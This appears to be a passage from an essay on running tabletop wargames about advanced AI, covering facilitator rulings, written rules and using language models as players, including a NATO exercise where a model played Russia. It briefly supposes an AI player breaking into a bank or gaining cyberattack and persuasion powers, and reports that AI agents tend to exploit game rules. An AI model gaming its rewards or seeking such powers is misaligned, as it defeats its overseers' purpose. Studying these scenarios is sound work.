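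Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results of players' actions in their early games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They tried to improve this model by keeping up with the research, and sometimes used random numbers to help decide outcomes. After each game, they asked players to record any disagreements with how actions had turned out. Later versions had written rules. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising*, these rules made the games more consistent and reduced the expertise facilitators needed.

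A written rule can make every ruling wrong in the same way, but players can check and argue about its assumptions, which they can't do when a ruling rests only on the claim that the AI is clever enough. For example, if the rule gives 500 copies a 99% chance of finding a flaw, a sceptic can work out that this assumes about a 1% chance for each copy and ask where that number came from.

The designer who tried out The Endgame proposed having the AI players begin as spectators and gain abilities such as cyberattacks or persuasion as companies released better models. Other players wouldn't know how capable the AI had become. This prevents a clever person from making an early AI too capable, but somebody still has to guess when each ability should arrive.

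I think facilitators should usually make the player supply the plan and use rulings only to supply the labour. If the player explains how the AI would get into a bank, the facilitator can reasonably grant it thousands of attempts. The AI will be less inventive than a real superintelligence, but observers can see which part came from the player and which from the facilitator. If a ruling decides the game, the organiser can run the game again with the opposite ruling.

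### A real model in the seat

A reader of the 2024 account thought that not having AIs play the AIs was a missed opportunity. Software for this already exists. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, which lets models, people or a mixture of both handle every stage of a text-based wargame, from preparing the scenario to analysing the result. One of its test cases was a tabletop exercise about an AI incident.

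When the game is about an existing model, having that model play itself removes most of the gaps. The model has its own speed, skills and memory, and it makes its own mistakes. The operator can also copy and reset it. The organiser still needs to give it the same instructions, tools and effort setting it would have outside the game.

A 30-minute round that stands for three months still gives the model too little time. One instance can write 88,000 words in the round, compared with 383 million in three months. Running about 4,400 instances at once would make up the word count, but they couldn't do three months of work in which each step depends on the last. Shortening the period each round represents helps more. In a crisis game where a 30-minute round stands for half an hour, the model needs no allowance for lost time.

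In November 2025, the National Security Institute ran a game that compressed time much less than Adler's, with five turns covering about 24 hours. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives faced a Russian side played by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has economic rights.

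When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. Some participants said the speed of its responses kept them under constant pressure. A person playing Russia or an AI would have struggled to create that pressure.

But Russia experts found the model too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, and it escalated step by step, whereas real Russian leaders have swung between restraint and sharp, disproportionate action. Wolfe puts this down partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation and gave no guidance on Putin's personal style, and partly to training on text that favours rational, consensus-style answers. ChatGPT 4.0 was already old by then, and a newer model with better instructions might do better.

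The model was playing a government, so it was also a role-player with gaps of its own. It would have gaps playing a superintelligence too, because telling it to be vastly more capable doesn't give it better plans, just as that instruction didn't help Adler. Wolfe suggests making the model list the alternatives it considered each turn and why it rejected them. This would be just as useful with a human player, because it would show the facilitator which options the player had missed.

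Models can introduce new distortions. *AI and Wargaming* warns that AI agents are particularly prone to exploiting the game's rules instead of addressing the problem it represents, unless designers specify carefully what to reward. In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each play the company that made them, and a jury system evaluates their behaviour and updates the simulated world. If the jurors are also models, they may accept a bad plan for the same reasons that the player proposed it, because models make some of the same mistakes. Organisers who use a model as the AI player should therefore be more hesitant to use one as the facilitator too.

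If a current model played the AI in a game set in 2029, it would be faster than any person, and the operator could copy and reset it. But it might plan worse than the AI it represents, and it could have weaknesses that developers will have fixed by then. The facilitator would have to make up for these shortcomings with rulings, much as for a human player.
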